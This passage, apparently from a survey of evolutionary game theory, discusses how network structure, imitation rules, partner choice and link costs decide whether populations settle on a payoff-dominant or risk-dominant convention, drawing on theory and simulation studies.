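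These two comparisons underlie Ille's condition for the trade-off between risk and payoff. Ille calls a start balanced if the groups playing each option have roughly the same average size after the first round. From a balanced start, the better option takes over if it passes the test at the corners. From an unbalanced start, where only a few small groups playing the better option survive the first round, it must pass the harder test along straight borders. The conflict game lies exactly on the limit for a balanced start and far below it for an unbalanced one, where the safe option takes over.

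Safe has an early advantage even when players are split evenly at random. It earns 70 on average in the first round, while better earns 50, so most players see a successful safe neighbour and copy it. Better survives where enough of its players happen to start side by side. A three-by-three block is enough, because all nine players can see the one in the middle, who earns 90 once the block is surrounded by safe players. Such a block is more likely to occur somewhere in a large population, which is how Ille explains why large populations reach the better option more often than small ones.

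In the upgrade game, the new option passes both tests. A new player on a straight border has five new neighbours and earns 1.25, while no old player earns more than 1. The new option can spread from a two-by-three block, because the two players in the middle of its long sides have five new neighbours each. An imitator needs to see only one new player doing well before switching, whereas a player using best response needs three new neighbours.

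With wider neighbourhoods on the lattice, more players must start together with the better option for it to survive. For one set of payoffs, Ille finds that the smallest self-sustaining group has 6 members when people interact and observe one place away, 14 at two places, 30 at three and 48 at four. A random start is less likely to contain a larger group, so the risk-dominant option wins more often as the range increases. This result assumes that players make no mistakes, whereas on the ring with mistakes a group of any size eventually forms, which is why a wider neighbourhood could help the better option there.

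### Other ways of copying

Copying the highest earner is an extreme rule. A more cautious imitator might compare the average earnings of each option among the players in view. Suppose that, in the conflict game at k = 1, three players in a row choose better and those around them choose safe. A player at the end of the row earns 50 and sees a better neighbour earning 90 and a safe neighbour earning 70. A player who copies the highest earner stays with better, but one who compares averages, counting their own 50, finds 70 for both options and might switch to safe.

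Vicario therefore expects the risk-dominant option to win for a wider set of payoffs on the ring if players compare averages. Chen, Chow and Wu (2013), in *Imitation, local interaction, and coordination*, studied this rule with two neighbours. They found that the payoff-dominant option survives in the long run for some payoffs, sometimes alongside the risk-dominant one, and that the risk-dominant option wins alone for the rest.

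Comparing averages can also make the most successful player give up a winning option. In Weidenholzer's example, two of three players use the same option and earn 1 and 0, while the third uses another and earns 2/3. The first option averages 1/2, so the player who earned 1 abandons it. Players who copy the highest earner never make this switch, but they ignore everyone who tried the same option and failed.

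If players copy the majority instead, payoffs don't matter, and both conventions are long-run outcomes in every game of this kind. Bergin and Lipman suggested that people who do well may make fewer mistakes, which could help the better option. But where the two options meet, players who choose the safe option earn more than their neighbours who choose the better one, so those neighbours would make more mistakes. Vicario leaves open which effect would be stronger.

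### When success counts only a little

The models so far assume that a player always copies someone they see earning even slightly more. Biologists often assume the opposite extreme, weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly change the chance that one player copies another. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak worked out how weak selection affects games on large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, d. Their method applies when d is at least three and a player's neighbours are rarely neighbours of one another, so it describes random regular networks better than rings.

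Under death–birth updating, a random player leaves, and a copy of one neighbour's option fills the empty place. A neighbour's chance of being copied rises slightly with its payoff. Among people, this could represent a newcomer who takes over a position and copies someone nearby.

Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, restates Ohtsuki and Nowak's result. The population behaves like a well-mixed one playing a modified game, in which we add a correction to what better earns against safe and subtract the same correction from what safe earns against better. Write BB for the payoff of better against better, BS for better against safe, SB for safe against better and SS for safe against safe. The correction is then

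[(d + 1)BB + BS − SB − (d + 1)SS] / [(d + 1)(d − 2)].

The better option is favoured, in the sense that it can take over from a share below one half, if it is risk-dominant in the modified game. Putting the correction into the usual test for risk dominance and simplifying gives

(d + 1)BB + (d − 1)BS > (d − 1)SB + (d + 1)SS.

The ordinary test for risk dominance gives all four payoffs equal weight. Here the payoffs from matching weigh more, because copying neighbours creates local groups in which players meet others using the same strategy more often than they would by chance. With three neighbours, matches count twice as much as mismatches. With a hundred, the weights are almost equal, and the condition approaches ordinary risk dominance.

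In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. In one version, two players who both choose the better option earn 5 each, a player who chooses it against a safe player earns 0, and a safe player earns 3 whatever the partner does. The condition becomes 5(d + 1) > 3(d − 1) + 3(d + 1), or d < 5. The better option is therefore favoured with three or four neighbours, neither option is favoured with five, and the safe option is favoured with six or more.

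The advantage depends on who competes with whom. Ohtsuki and Nowak also studied imitation updating, in which a random player either keeps their option or copies a neighbour's. The player's own payoff counts alongside the neighbours' payoffs in this choice. Under birth–death updating, the whole population competes to be copied, and the winner's option replaces a random neighbour's. We can use Ohtsuki and Nowak's corrections to calculate what share of the population must choose the better option in the stag hunt before that option tends to spread.

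| Number of neighbours | Death–birth | Imitation | Birth–death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 46% | 53% | 70% |
| 5 | 50% | 54% | 67% |
| 10 | 56% | 57% | 63% |
| Complete population | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Having few neighbours helps the better option under death–birth updating, helps it less under imitation and harms it under birth–death updating. Under birth–death updating, the correction for having few neighbours has the same sign as the ordinary test for risk dominance, so it can only strengthen the option that was already risk-dominant.

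None of these rules helps the better strategy in the conflict game. Under death–birth updating, the condition is 10(d + 1) > 50(d − 1), which fails for every network with two or more neighbours. The share that better needs stays close to 70 per cent, whether players have four neighbours or a million. Players who match on better earn only 10 more than players who match on safe, but a better player paired with a safe player earns 50 less than that partner. A moderate extra weight on matches cannot make up for that gap. In the stag hunt, the corresponding figures are 2 and 3.

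Players in real networks rarely all have the same number of neighbours. Cassese extends the analysis to networks made up of communities, each with its own number of neighbours per member and few links to the others. For a game with BS = 0, SB = 1 and SS = 2, death–birth updating on a regular network with d neighbours per player favours better if BB exceeds (3d + 1)/(d + 1). This threshold is 2.5 with three neighbours and about 2.8 with ten, compared with 3 in a complete population. In a network of communities, Cassese finds numerically that BB only has to exceed the average of the communities' thresholds, weighted by their sizes. If the population is split evenly between communities with three and ten neighbours, BB must exceed about 2.7. The half with fewer neighbours can thus help the other half reach an option it would be less likely to reach alone.

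In the stag hunt, having more neighbours helps the better strategy when players copy the highest earner but hinders it under death–birth updating. On a large ring where players copy the highest earner, safe wins with two neighbours (k = 1) and better wins with four (k = 2) or more, until the neighbourhood becomes too large relative to the population. At k = 1, each better player in an isolated pair earns 2.5, less than the 3 that safe guarantees. At k = 2, the middle players in a block of four better players earn 3.75, which is enough to convert the safe players who see them. Under death–birth updating with weak selection, a single high earner has little influence. The outcome depends on how often better players meet each other on average, and additional neighbours make those meetings less frequent.

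## Theory: players who choose their own partners

On a fixed network, a player who wants to try the better option must still interact with the same neighbours, whatever those neighbours choose. In practice, people can often change jobs, join another club or stop calling someone, so they choose the range of their interactions as well as their option.

### Moving somewhere else

Weidenholzer's survey describes a model by Jeffrey Ely in which players live in one of two places, play with everyone in the same place and earn the average payoff. When players revise their choices, they pick an option and a place at the same time by best response, with rare mistakes.

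Suppose 100 players of the conflict game all live in one place and play the safe strategy. One of them moves to the empty place by mistake and chooses the better strategy. This player has nobody to play with, but anyone who follows will earn 90 instead of 80, so everyone follows. One mistake is enough to reach the better convention, while about 30 players must make mistakes at the same time to bring back the safe one. The better convention is therefore the long-run outcome. On a ring, two safe players convert their neighbours because the neighbours cannot move away, whereas here they can.

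Jörg Oechssler studied how the starting point affects the outcome when players can move, and found that the better option is more likely to win when there are many small places. A rough calculation shows why. If 100 players choose at random and all live in one place, the chance that enough of them start with the better option for it to win is a few in 100,000. If they live in twenty places of five, four players with the better option are enough to win over the fifth, and the chance that some place starts with four or more is at least 98 per cent. Players elsewhere can then move there.

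These results depend on places having room for the players who want to move there. Anwar limited the number of players each place can hold, and the outcome depends on the limit. Suppose each of the two places can hold 80 of the 100 players. If the players in one place play better, it fills up, and the remaining 20 stay in the other place and play safe. Switching the full place to safe takes 24 mistakes (30 per cent of 80). If everyone in both places plays safe, 14 mistakes (70 per cent of 20) are enough to switch one place to better when it has only 20 players. In the long run, therefore, players in one place play better and those in the other play safe.

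With room for only 60 in each place, the same two numbers are 18 and 28, and everyone ends up choosing safe. In the conflict game, the outcome changes at a capacity of 70 per cent of the population. Restricted movement thus preserves both options only if the restriction is fairly loose, because a tight one leaves two separate complete populations that each settle on safe.

In a model by Dieckmann, only limits on movement prevent the better convention. Without such limits, players adopt it even though they cannot see clearly what happens elsewhere and do not always reach the place they choose.

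### Paying for each link

Moving house ends all of a person's relationships at once. In *Network formation and social coordination*, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) instead let players choose partners one by one and pay for each link. In the version Weidenholzer presents, players earn only from links they pay for, and their total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from those links rather than the average.

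If a link costs less than 10 in the conflict game, every link is worth having, since even a player who chooses the better strategy against a partner who chooses the safe one earns 10. Everyone therefore links to everyone, and in such a complete population players settle on the safe strategy in the long run.

If a link costs between 10 and 60, safe players still link to everyone, because they earn at least 60 from any partner. Better players drop their links to safe players, which would lose them money. Let κ be the cost of a link and x the share of the others who play safe. Per potential partner,

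- playing safe earns 60 + 20x − κ;
- playing better earns (1 − x)(90 − κ).

The two are equal at x = 30/(110 − κ), the new critical share for safe. This share rises with the cost κ because players who choose better can now avoid the mismatches that made that option risky. When κ exceeds 60, players who choose safe also stop linking to those who choose better, and the critical share becomes (90 − κ)/(170 − 2κ). The table gives the results for 101 players.

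| Cost of a link | Critical share of safe | Mistakes, better to safe | Mistakes, safe to better | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.30 | 30 | 70 | Safe |
| 30 | 0.375 | 38 | 63 | Safe |
| 50 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | Both |
| 60 | 0.60 | 60 | 40 | Better |
| 70 | 0.67 | 67 | 34 | Better |

The cut-off is a link cost of 50 (80 + 60 − 90 in terms of the payoffs). This is high, since it is more than half of what a player earns from the best possible match. Link costs also favour the better option in the upgrade game, although it prevails in the long run even without them. A cost of 0.5 lowers the critical share of the new option from one third to one quarter.

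In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's main version, players also earn from links that others pay for. Again, players settle on the safe strategy when the cost of a link is below some threshold and on the better strategy when it is above. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Network Formation and Social Coordination*, the result also holds if both players must propose a link or if one may refuse it.

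### Averages and totals

In Ely's model, players move freely and end up on the better option, whereas players who can link freely end up on the safe one. The results differ because the two models count payoffs differently.

Suppose a player using the safe strategy has 99 partners who also use it, and could exchange them all for one better partner. The exchange would raise the player's average payoff from 80 to 90 but reduce the total from 7,920 to 90. Ely's players care about the average, so they would make the exchange, but players who care about the total would not. Even a bad match adds to the total, and players who keep every match cannot escape the influence of the majority. Ely also considered total payoffs and found that the safe strategy can then win for some payoff values.

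On a fixed network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, a player's best response is the same whether payoffs are totalled or averaged across partners. The choice matters only once players can change how many partners they have, and which measure is appropriate depends on the activity. The total suits a trader, who profits from each additional deal, while the average suits someone with one free evening a week, who cares more about how well it goes than about how many people would have been available.

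### A limited number of links

People can maintain only a limited number of contacts, however little effort each one takes. In *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination*, Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2014) therefore limit the number of links each player can maintain, but still add up each player's payoffs across links. Players again earn only from their own links, or any payoff they receive from other people's links does not depend on which option those people choose.

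Suppose 101 players of the conflict game may each have up to ten links, and each link costs at most 10. Everyone plays the safe strategy until nine players switch to the better strategy by mistake. A safe player who keeps ten safe partners earns 800 before costs. By switching to the better strategy and linking to those nine players and one safe player, they would earn 9 × 90 + 10 = 820, so everyone switches. Reversing this takes 92 mistakes, which leave too few players of the better strategy to fill their links with one another. The table shows how this changes with the limit on links.

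| Links allowed | Mistakes, safe to better | Mistakes, better to safe | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 92 | Better |
| 30 | 27 | 74 | Better |
| 50 | 44 | 57 | Better |
| 60 | 50 | 50 | Both |
| 80 | 60 | 40 | Safe |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | Safe |

When players can have only a few links, taking one partner means giving up another, so they care about the quality of their partners much as they do when payoffs are averages. Staudigl and Weidenholzer prove that if players can link to at most half of the others, they settle on the better option at every link cost low enough for links to form. A similar result holds for games with more than two options if one is payoff-dominant and the population is large.

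The limit can also come from rising costs. If each link costs more than the last, players eventually stop adding them. In a large population, safe wins if even the last possible link costs no more than the worst payoff, which is 10 in the conflict game. Better wins if the cost of another link passes 90 before a player has linked to half the population.

When players with few links switch to the better option, those with more links can follow. In one of Staudigl and Weidenholzer's examples, links are free, two of the 101 players may have only one link each, and the others may have two, three and so on up to 100. Everyone plays the safe option until the player allowed 100 links chooses the better one by mistake. The two players allowed one link each then link to that player and switch. Three players now use the better option, so the player allowed two links can link only to players using it,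 and switches too. The rest switch in the same way, in order of how many links they may have. In the conflict game, no single mistake reverses this change, so players settle on the better option even though some can link to almost everybody.

### Changing partners and options separately

Players in these models can drop old partners, find new ones and change their option in a single step. Watts and Jackson (2001), in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, separate these decisions. In each period, two players consider the link between them. They form it only if at least one gains and neither loses, but either can end it alone. Both bear the cost of the link. Then one player reconsiders their option, taking the network as given.

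For a conflict game with at least five players, their results are:

- below a link cost of 10, everyone links to everyone and safe is the only long-run outcome;
- between 10 and 80, everyone links to everyone and both conventions are long-run outcomes;
- between 80 and 90, only the better convention is, because links between safe players no longer pay.

In the middle case, suppose a link costs 20, everyone plays the safe strategy, and two players switch to the better strategy by mistake. Each now loses 10 on every link to a safe player and cuts those links as they come up. The two keep the link between them, which earns each player 70, and they have no reason to switch back. A third player who later makes the same mistake can join them, and the group grows one mistake at a time until it includes everyone. A safe group can grow among better players in the same way, because the better players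 cut their links to it. Two mistakes are therefore enough to start the move in either direction, and risk dominance no longer gives the safe strategy an advantage.

In the upgrade game, this result means that if the link cost is between 0 and 1, the old option becomes a long-run outcome alongside the new one, even though it is neither the better option nor the risk-dominant one. On a fixed network where everyone has at least two neighbours, only the new option is a long-run outcome. The freedom to choose partners protects a small group from the majority equally well whether its members are adopting the new option or going back to the old one.

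A limit on the number of links hardly changes which options survive in Watts and Jackson's model, but it is decisive in Staudigl and Weidenholzer's. The timing of decisions explains the difference. The need for consent does not seem to, since Goyal and Vega-Redondo's result still holds when links require consent. Staudigl and Weidenholzer show the effect of timing by letting players have two free links but change only one of them when they change their option. Suppose all play the better option and everyone else happens to be linked to the same two players, who then switch to the safe one by mistake. Each of the others can replace only one of the two, so at least half their partners play the safe option, and they switch to it too. Two mistakes can also lead from the safe option to the better one, so both conventions are long-run outcomes.

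### Links that other people maintain

*Lock-in through passive connections* (Cui and Weidenholzer, 2018) keeps the limit on links but lets players earn from the links they receive as well as those they choose. To explain why players may care about links they did not choose, Cui and Weidenholzer contrast a phone call or a trade, which benefits both sides whoever started it, with borrowing a videocassette, which mainly benefits the borrower.

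If each player in the conflict game can form one link, at a cost below 10, a safe player who links to one safe player and receives a link from another earns 160 before costs. Switching to better and linking to a better player would bring 90 from the new partner but only 10 from the safe player who still links to them, for a total of 100, so the player stays with safe. A safe player who receives no links would earn 90 instead of 80 by making the same switch, and therefore switches.

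Three safe players who link to one another in a circle can therefore stay on safe while everyone else plays the better strategy. All three would gain by switching together, but none will switch alone, even though each is free to choose any partner. Larger groups on safe tend to break up, because players who are indifferent between safe partners sometimes redirect their links, and any player left without an incoming link leaves the group. If each player may have L links, a lasting group on safe has at most 2L + 1 members, the largest number who can all be linked to one another.

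The long-run outcome may be safe, better or a mixture, depending on the payoffs, the number of links and the size of the population. For the conflict game with ten links each, Cui and Weidenholzer's formulas imply that it takes nine mistakes to leave the safe convention, five to move from the better convention to a mixture and six to move back. In a large enough population, the long-run outcome is therefore a mixture, with 20 or 21 players on safe and the rest on better. If the payoff from better were much higher than 90, all players would be on better in the long run.

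This kind of lock-in does occur, but it affects few players. Those 21 players would be about 2 per cent of a population of a thousand, and their number does not grow with the population. Cui and Weidenholzer note that the model allows only one such group, whereas competing standards usually have many separate clusters of users.

### Choosing the range itself

None of these models gives players a location. In *Endogenous neighborhood formation in a local coordination model with negative network externalities*, Fagiolo (2005) puts players back on a ring and lets each choose a neighbourhood range. A player earns the share of neighbours who play the same strategy, minus a cost that rises with the range. Players revise one at a time and always choose a best response. Sometimes the revising player may also widen or narrow the range by one place. Because two players may choose different ranges,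 one can count the other as a neighbour without being counted in return.

If both of a player's nearest neighbours match it, the player already has a perfect score, so a wider range would only add to the cost. If only one matches, the score is one half. Widening the range to two places could raise the score to three quarters at most, which is worthwhile only if the extra cost is below one quarter. Neighbourhoods therefore tend to shrink. In Fagiolo's simulations, players usually end up with small neighbourhoods and a high level of matching, higher than when ranges are fixed. Large populations do better than small ones if the initial neighbourhoods are not too small.

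Players are not guaranteed to all choose the same option. Eleven players, each with a range of one, can remain split six to five whatever the cost of neighbours. The two options in this model are equally good, so the results show how well players match and what range they choose, but not whether they would settle on an inferior option.

### What a fixed range takes for granted

Fagiolo points out that researchers usually justify a fixed network on the grounds that people change partners much more slowly than they change options. This is reasonable for office colleagues who can install a different program in an afternoon, but less reasonable for people who can find new contacts as easily as a new program.

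Where players do change partners quickly, a result for a given range may describe a network that would not last. Play on the ring reaches its long-run outcome quickly because each player has few, closely connected neighbours. Watts and Jackson observe that if the cost of links is low enough, players will link to everyone instead, and play will no longer reach that outcome quickly.

How many mistakes it takes to change convention also depends on whether players can cut their links, not only on the network they end up with. At a link cost of 20 in Watts and Jackson's model, all 101 players of the conflict game would be linked to one another in either convention, as in a fixed complete population. In the fixed population, a move from the safe convention to the better one takes 70 mistakes at once, but when players can cut their links, two players can start the move and the others can follow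 one by one.

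## Simulations across ranges and network types

Proofs about the long run assume that mistakes become vanishingly rare, and many also need a population that is large relative to its neighbourhoods. On a ring of 101 players, for example, the theorem on copying the highest earner does not determine the outcome of the conflict game for any range from 5 to 49. Researchers can simulate any range, mistake rate and number of rounds to see which strategies players adopt, but the results hold only for the payoffs and networks they tried.

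### A million rings

In the largest study of this kind, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran 1,118,149 simulations of players on a ring who copy the highest earner they can see. Matching on the better option pays 1 and matching on the safe one pays 0.7. In a mismatch, the safe player gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing. The critical share of safe players is therefore 5/12 (about 0.42), so the better option is at less of a disadvantage than in the conflict game.

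Each run used new random values for the main features of the model:

- the ring had between 20 and 60 players;
- the range k was anything from 1 to just under half the ring;
- the information range m, drawn separately, was anything from 1 to half the ring;
- the mistake rate was between 1 and 10 per cent;
- in half the runs, players met only a random selection of their neighbours in each round.

Players started on either option with equal probability and played for 200,000 rounds. Because at least one player often chose differently from the rest, the researchers looked only at the rounds in which everyone chose the same option and counted how many of those were on the better one.

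| Share of matched rounds on the better option | All runs | Players meet all neighbours | Players meet some neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players see beyond their neighbours (m > k) | 74.7% | 63.9% | 85.5% |
| They do not (m ≤ k) | 39.0% | 26.4% | 51.7% |
| Relatively large ring, N > (2k + 1)² | 93.6% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Relatively small ring | 51.3% | 38.1% | 64.6% |
| Large ring and m > k | 99.2% | 98.3% | 100% |
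| At least one of these conditions fails | 51.1% | 38.1% | 64.3% |

The 99.2 per cent figure is for runs that met both conditions of the theorem on players who can observe others beyond those they play with. Reassuringly, the theorem's prediction holds at mistake rates of up to 10 per cent.

To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a regression to the odds that the population played the better strategy rather than the safe one. With everything else held fixed, extending the range by one place lowered these odds by about 17 per cent. Extending the information range by one place raised them by 8 per cent, and adding one player to the ring raised them by 2 per cent. The effect of range was negative in every subset of runs examined. The better strategy was more likely when players met fewer of their neighbours, much as random pairing favours it in theory.

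The starting point still mattered after 200,000 rounds. The better option accounted for 74.0 per cent of matched rounds when more than half the players began on it, and 37.1 per cent when fewer than half did. The researchers also repeated every run without mistakes. Almost all of these runs settled, and 55.1 per cent of them ended on the better option. Settling took an average of 261 rounds on the better option and 474 on the safe one. In the runs with mistakes, the better option's overall share was almost the same, at about 56 per cent. Many populations had therefore probably stayed near the convention they first reached, so the results partly describe the medium run as well as the long run.

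The effect of range remained negative when the regression controlled for where each run would have gone without mistakes. Under the same control, the benefit of a larger ring persisted only where players could see beyond their neighbours. More frequent mistakes helped the better option but made a wide range more harmful to it. How players broke ties and whether they all revised their choices at once made no difference.

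### Why range hurts here and helps in the theorem

The ring theorem for imitation shows that players on a large ring switch from the safe option to the better one when the number of neighbours rises from two to a few more. Most of the simulations fall outside the conditions under which the theorem shows that a larger range helps, so they do not contradict it, though they seem to.

With these payoffs, a block of players choosing the better option can grow once k is at least 2. The theorem then guarantees the better option if N exceeds 2k(2k + 1), which means more than 20 players at k = 2 and more than 42 at k = 3. Because the simulated ranges went up to 29, only about 7 per cent of the runs met these conditions. Another 6 per cent had k = 1, where the theorem predicts the safe option. The remaining runs, almost nine in ten, had wider neighbourhoods, and theory suggests that widening them further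 eventually favours the safe option. A regression that fits one slope to all the runs mostly reflects these remaining runs.

The theorem also widens k and m together, because its players see exactly the people they play with. The regression widens k while holding m fixed, so players interact with more people without seeing any further. We can get closer to the theorem's comparison by adding the two regression coefficients:

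| Runs | One more place of k | One more place of m | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.188 | +0.078 | −0.110 |
| Relatively large rings | −0.362 | +0.637 | +0.275 |

On relatively large rings, where k can be at most 3, increasing both k and m by one raises the odds of the better option by about 32 per cent. Across all runs, the same change lowers the odds by about 10 per cent. This is a rough check, because k and m were equal in only about one run in twenty, but both effects have the sign we would expect from the theorem. The conclusion that more interaction means less coordination on the better option holds for most of the rings in the study, but we should not apply it to the step from two neighbours to four or six on a large ring.

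### Random networks

Raducha and San Miguel (2021), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, simulated play on random regular networks, mostly with 1,000 players. Players began split evenly at random between the two strategies, then revised one at a time without mistakes. The paper compared best response, copying the highest-earning neighbour, and the replicator rule, under which a player picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

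Under best response and the replicator rule, the population settled on the risk-dominant option whether each player had 8, 32, 128 or all 999 other players as neighbours. The result was the same in larger networks.

The number of neighbours did matter when players copied the highest earner. In one set of payoffs, matching on better pays 2, matching on safe pays 1, and in a mismatch the safe player gets 0 while the other loses b. At b = 0 this is the upgrade game. Once b exceeds 1, safe is risk-dominant and wins in a complete population. With fewer neighbours, better still wins for b above 1, up to a critical loss that depends on the number of neighbours.

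Raducha and San Miguel found that, up to about 250 neighbours, the critical value of b + 1 is inversely proportional to the number of neighbours raised to the power 0.17. Since b + 1 cannot fall below 2, its value in a complete population, this relation gives a minimum critical loss for smaller numbers of neighbours. The last column of the table suggests why having few neighbours helps. For b = 2, it gives the chance that a player starts with a neighbour on the better option who earns at least 1, the most any safe player can earn.

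| Number of neighbours | Critical loss b | Chance of seeing such a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 or more | 45% |
| 32 | 1.8 or more | 5% |
| 100 | 1.3 or more | Almost none |
| 999 | 1 | None |

To earn that much, a player on the better option needs three quarters of their neighbours to be on it too. With eight neighbours, this often happens by chance, and those who see the lucky player copy them. With a hundred, almost every player's neighbours are split nearly evenly, and the safe option earns more at an even split.

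The conflict game's payoffs are well outside those that Raducha and San Miguel mapped. In that game, a player choosing the better option would need at least seven of eight neighbours to choose it too in order to earn the 80 that safe players can get from one another. Only 13 per cent of players would start with a neighbour in that position. Their results therefore do not show that having few neighbours would rescue the better option in the conflict game.

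Too few neighbours can prevent agreement. When both options have the same payoff, players need at least four neighbours to agree under best response or the replicator rule. If they copy the highest earner, agreement begins to appear at about nine neighbours in a network of 1,000, and this threshold rises slowly with network size. Even with 60 neighbours, some runs froze with both options in use. In the games with unequal options, imitators with fewer than eight neighbours reached either the better option or no agreement.

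Raducha and San Miguel note that this reverses the result for rings, where a wider range helped the better option, and attribute the reversal to the more complex network. The network is probably part of the explanation. On a ring, a wider range lets players using the safe option see further into a block of players using the better one, but small groups on a random network have too few links among themselves to shield any members from outside players.

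But the two results also differ in how the better option gets started. On the ring, mistakes eventually create a block of players who choose it. The random-network simulations allow no mistakes, so the first such groups have to appear by chance in the starting state. Ille's lattice simulations also allowed no mistakes, and a wider neighbourhood again helped the risk-dominant option, even though a lattice is as orderly as a ring. A fair test of the network's effect would have the better option start in the same way on both networks.

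### Density, clustering and communities

Under best response, the number of neighbours may still affect how many players must start on an option for it to win. Dall'Asta simulated best response on random networks of 10,000 players, with a critical share of 0.3 for the better option, close to that of the upgrade game. Raising the average number of neighbours from 6 to 10 increased the number of players who had to start on the better option before the rest would follow.

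The result changes if people need a fixed number of adopting neighbours instead of a fixed share. Dall'Asta also lowered the critical share to 0.18 when raising the average number of neighbours to 10, so that a typical player still needed about two adopting neighbours. The population then reached the better option more easily than before. Someone who joins a messaging service once two friends have joined is more likely to do so if they have many friends, but having many friends gives no such advantage to someone who needs 30 per cent of them to join.

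Dall'Asta varied clustering separately, on networks where players had about four neighbours each. More triangles made the better option easier to reach, because adopters could reinforce one another locally. This differs from the finding that clustering hinders spread from a single adopter on sparse random networks. Here the adopters are scattered through the population from the start, so a player may already have one adopting neighbour and need only a second.

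Dall'Asta then made the better option slightly risky, with a critical share of 0.55. If few players started on it, everyone soon ended up on the safe option. When at least half started on it, the average number of neighbours had little effect on which option won, though populations with more neighbours got stuck with a mix of the two options less often. Long-range links had a clearer effect. In a ring where each player had four neighbours, the population reached the better option more often as Dall'Asta replaced more of the links with random ones.

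This supports the claim that local interaction traps players, in the case where theory predicts it. Random links break up the small adjacent groups from which the safe strategy spreads on a ring. Dall'Asta also concludes that greater connectivity makes it easier to reach the better option, but in these simulations the benefit came much more from where the links went than from how many there were.

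Real social networks are divided into communities, whose members are linked mostly to one another. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, studied best response on one such network, in which 1,024 researchers in genetic programming are linked if they have co-written a paper. They compared it with an artificial social network, a random network and one with a few highly connected players. Players had about six neighbours on average in all four networks.

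In one game, players who match get 0.55 on the better option and 0.45 on the other, and players who mismatch get nothing, so the better option is also risk-dominant. When players made no mistakes, about 83 or 84 per cent ended up on the better option in examples from the two social networks, and some communities stayed on the inferior one. These communities are cohesive in Morris's sense. On the other two networks, the whole population generally moved to one option or the other.

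With a mistake rate of 2 per cent, communities had the opposite effect. The better option needed a smaller payoff advantage to take over the social networks than to take over the other two. Once mistakes have established the better option in one community, its members support one another, and the option can spread from there. Communities can therefore delay the move away from an inferior option if people never experiment and speed it up if they do.

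Tomassini and Pestelacci simulated games in which the better option is risky. When players made no mistakes, communities sometimes helped the better option survive where it would otherwise have disappeared, but they also helped the safe option survive where the better one would otherwise have taken over. Their conclusion that clustering and communities promote efficient outcomes is therefore a little too strong for these games.

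Small networks can remain divided too. McAlister and Fefferman (2024), in *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation*, listed every equilibrium on networks of up to seven players when all options have equal payoffs. With six players, more than half of all connected networks allow stable disagreement. In their simulations of larger random networks, players agreed on one option more often when there were more links. Agreement is easier if one option has an advantage. In the best-response simulations in *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025), 30 players had about four neighbours each, and the favoured option had a critical share of 0.37. The most likely outcome was that all players chose that option.

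### Extra links when players keep making mistakes

Logit choice keeps noise fixed, so we can ask how an extra link changes the share of time a population spends at each convention. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024) prove in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate* that every added link increases the long-run probability that all players choose what they call the optimal action. They compare this effect to the wisdom of crowds.

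Zhang and Vasconcelos, however, define the optimal action as the risk-dominant one, which may be the inferior option. Suppose players decide whether to join a shared task. Joining yields 0.3 for each neighbour who also joins and loses 0.7 for each who does not, while staying out always yields 0. Joining has a critical share of 0.7, like the better option in the conflict game. Everyone would gain if all joined, but under this definition staying out is optimal, and each new link makes it more likely that everybody stays out. If the loss were 0.3 and the gain 0.7, each new link would favour joining.

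Part of the effect arises because players add up their earnings over all their links. A new link therefore raises the stakes for the two players it joins, and under logit choice, players make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. If players earned the average over their links instead, a new link would not raise the stakes in this way.

The table compares what more neighbours or links do under each rule.

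| Study | Rule | Network | Start and mistakes | Effect of more neighbours or links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Copy highest earner | Ring, 20 to 60 players | Even split, frequent mistakes | Usually favours safe; at short range, can favour better if players also see further |
| Raducha and San Miguel (2021) | Copy highest earner | Random regular | Even split, no mistakes | Favours safe, once players have enough neighbours to agree |
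| Raducha and San Miguel (2021) | Best response or replicator | Random regular | Even split, no mistakes | None; the risk-dominant option wins |
| Dall'Asta | Best response, better option also safe | Random | Various shares, no mistakes | Better needs a larger start if the critical share is fixed, a smaller one if the number of adopting neighbours is fixed |
| Dall'Asta | Best response, better option risky | Random | Various shares, no mistakes | Little effect on which option wins |
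| Zhang and Vasconcelos | Logit, total payoffs | Any connected network | Long run, fixed noise | Favours the risk-dominant option |

Having more neighbours does not by itself reliably lead players to settle on the better option in any of these studies when that option is risky. Dall'Asta's long-range links come closest, but they replace local links instead of adding to them, and they help only if the better option already has substantial support.

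### Players who belong to two networks

People often interact in several settings, such as work and home, and may have to use the same option in both. Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks*, simulated two networks, or layers, that share some players, who must use the same option on both. The same option is better on both layers but risk-dominant on only one, so one layer resembles the upgrade game and the other resembles the conflict game.

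With no shared players, each layer settles on its own risk-dominant option, so one of them ends up on the inferior option. When enough players are shared, both layers usually settle on the same option. Although the two layers pull equally hard in opposite directions, the outcome is not always an even chance:

- Under the replicator rule, with eight neighbours per layer, there is often a middle range of overlap in which both layers always choose the better option. With more overlap either option can win, though better usually wins more often.
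- Under best response, also with eight neighbours, no amount of overlap guarantees the better option. Once the layers agree, each option wins about half the time. If the two games are very different, even complete overlap can leave the population split.
- When players copy the highest earner, sharing even a few players is enough to make the layers agree. If the games differ enough, they agree on the better option over a range of overlaps.

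The last result is surprising because everyone on a layer interacted with everyone else on it. On a single complete network, copying the highest earner leads to the risk-dominant option, as *Learning and coordinating in a multilayer network* (2014) also notes in its summary of earlier simulations. Connecting a population to another setting where the better option is safe can therefore move it away from the inferior option without shrinking its neighbourhoods.

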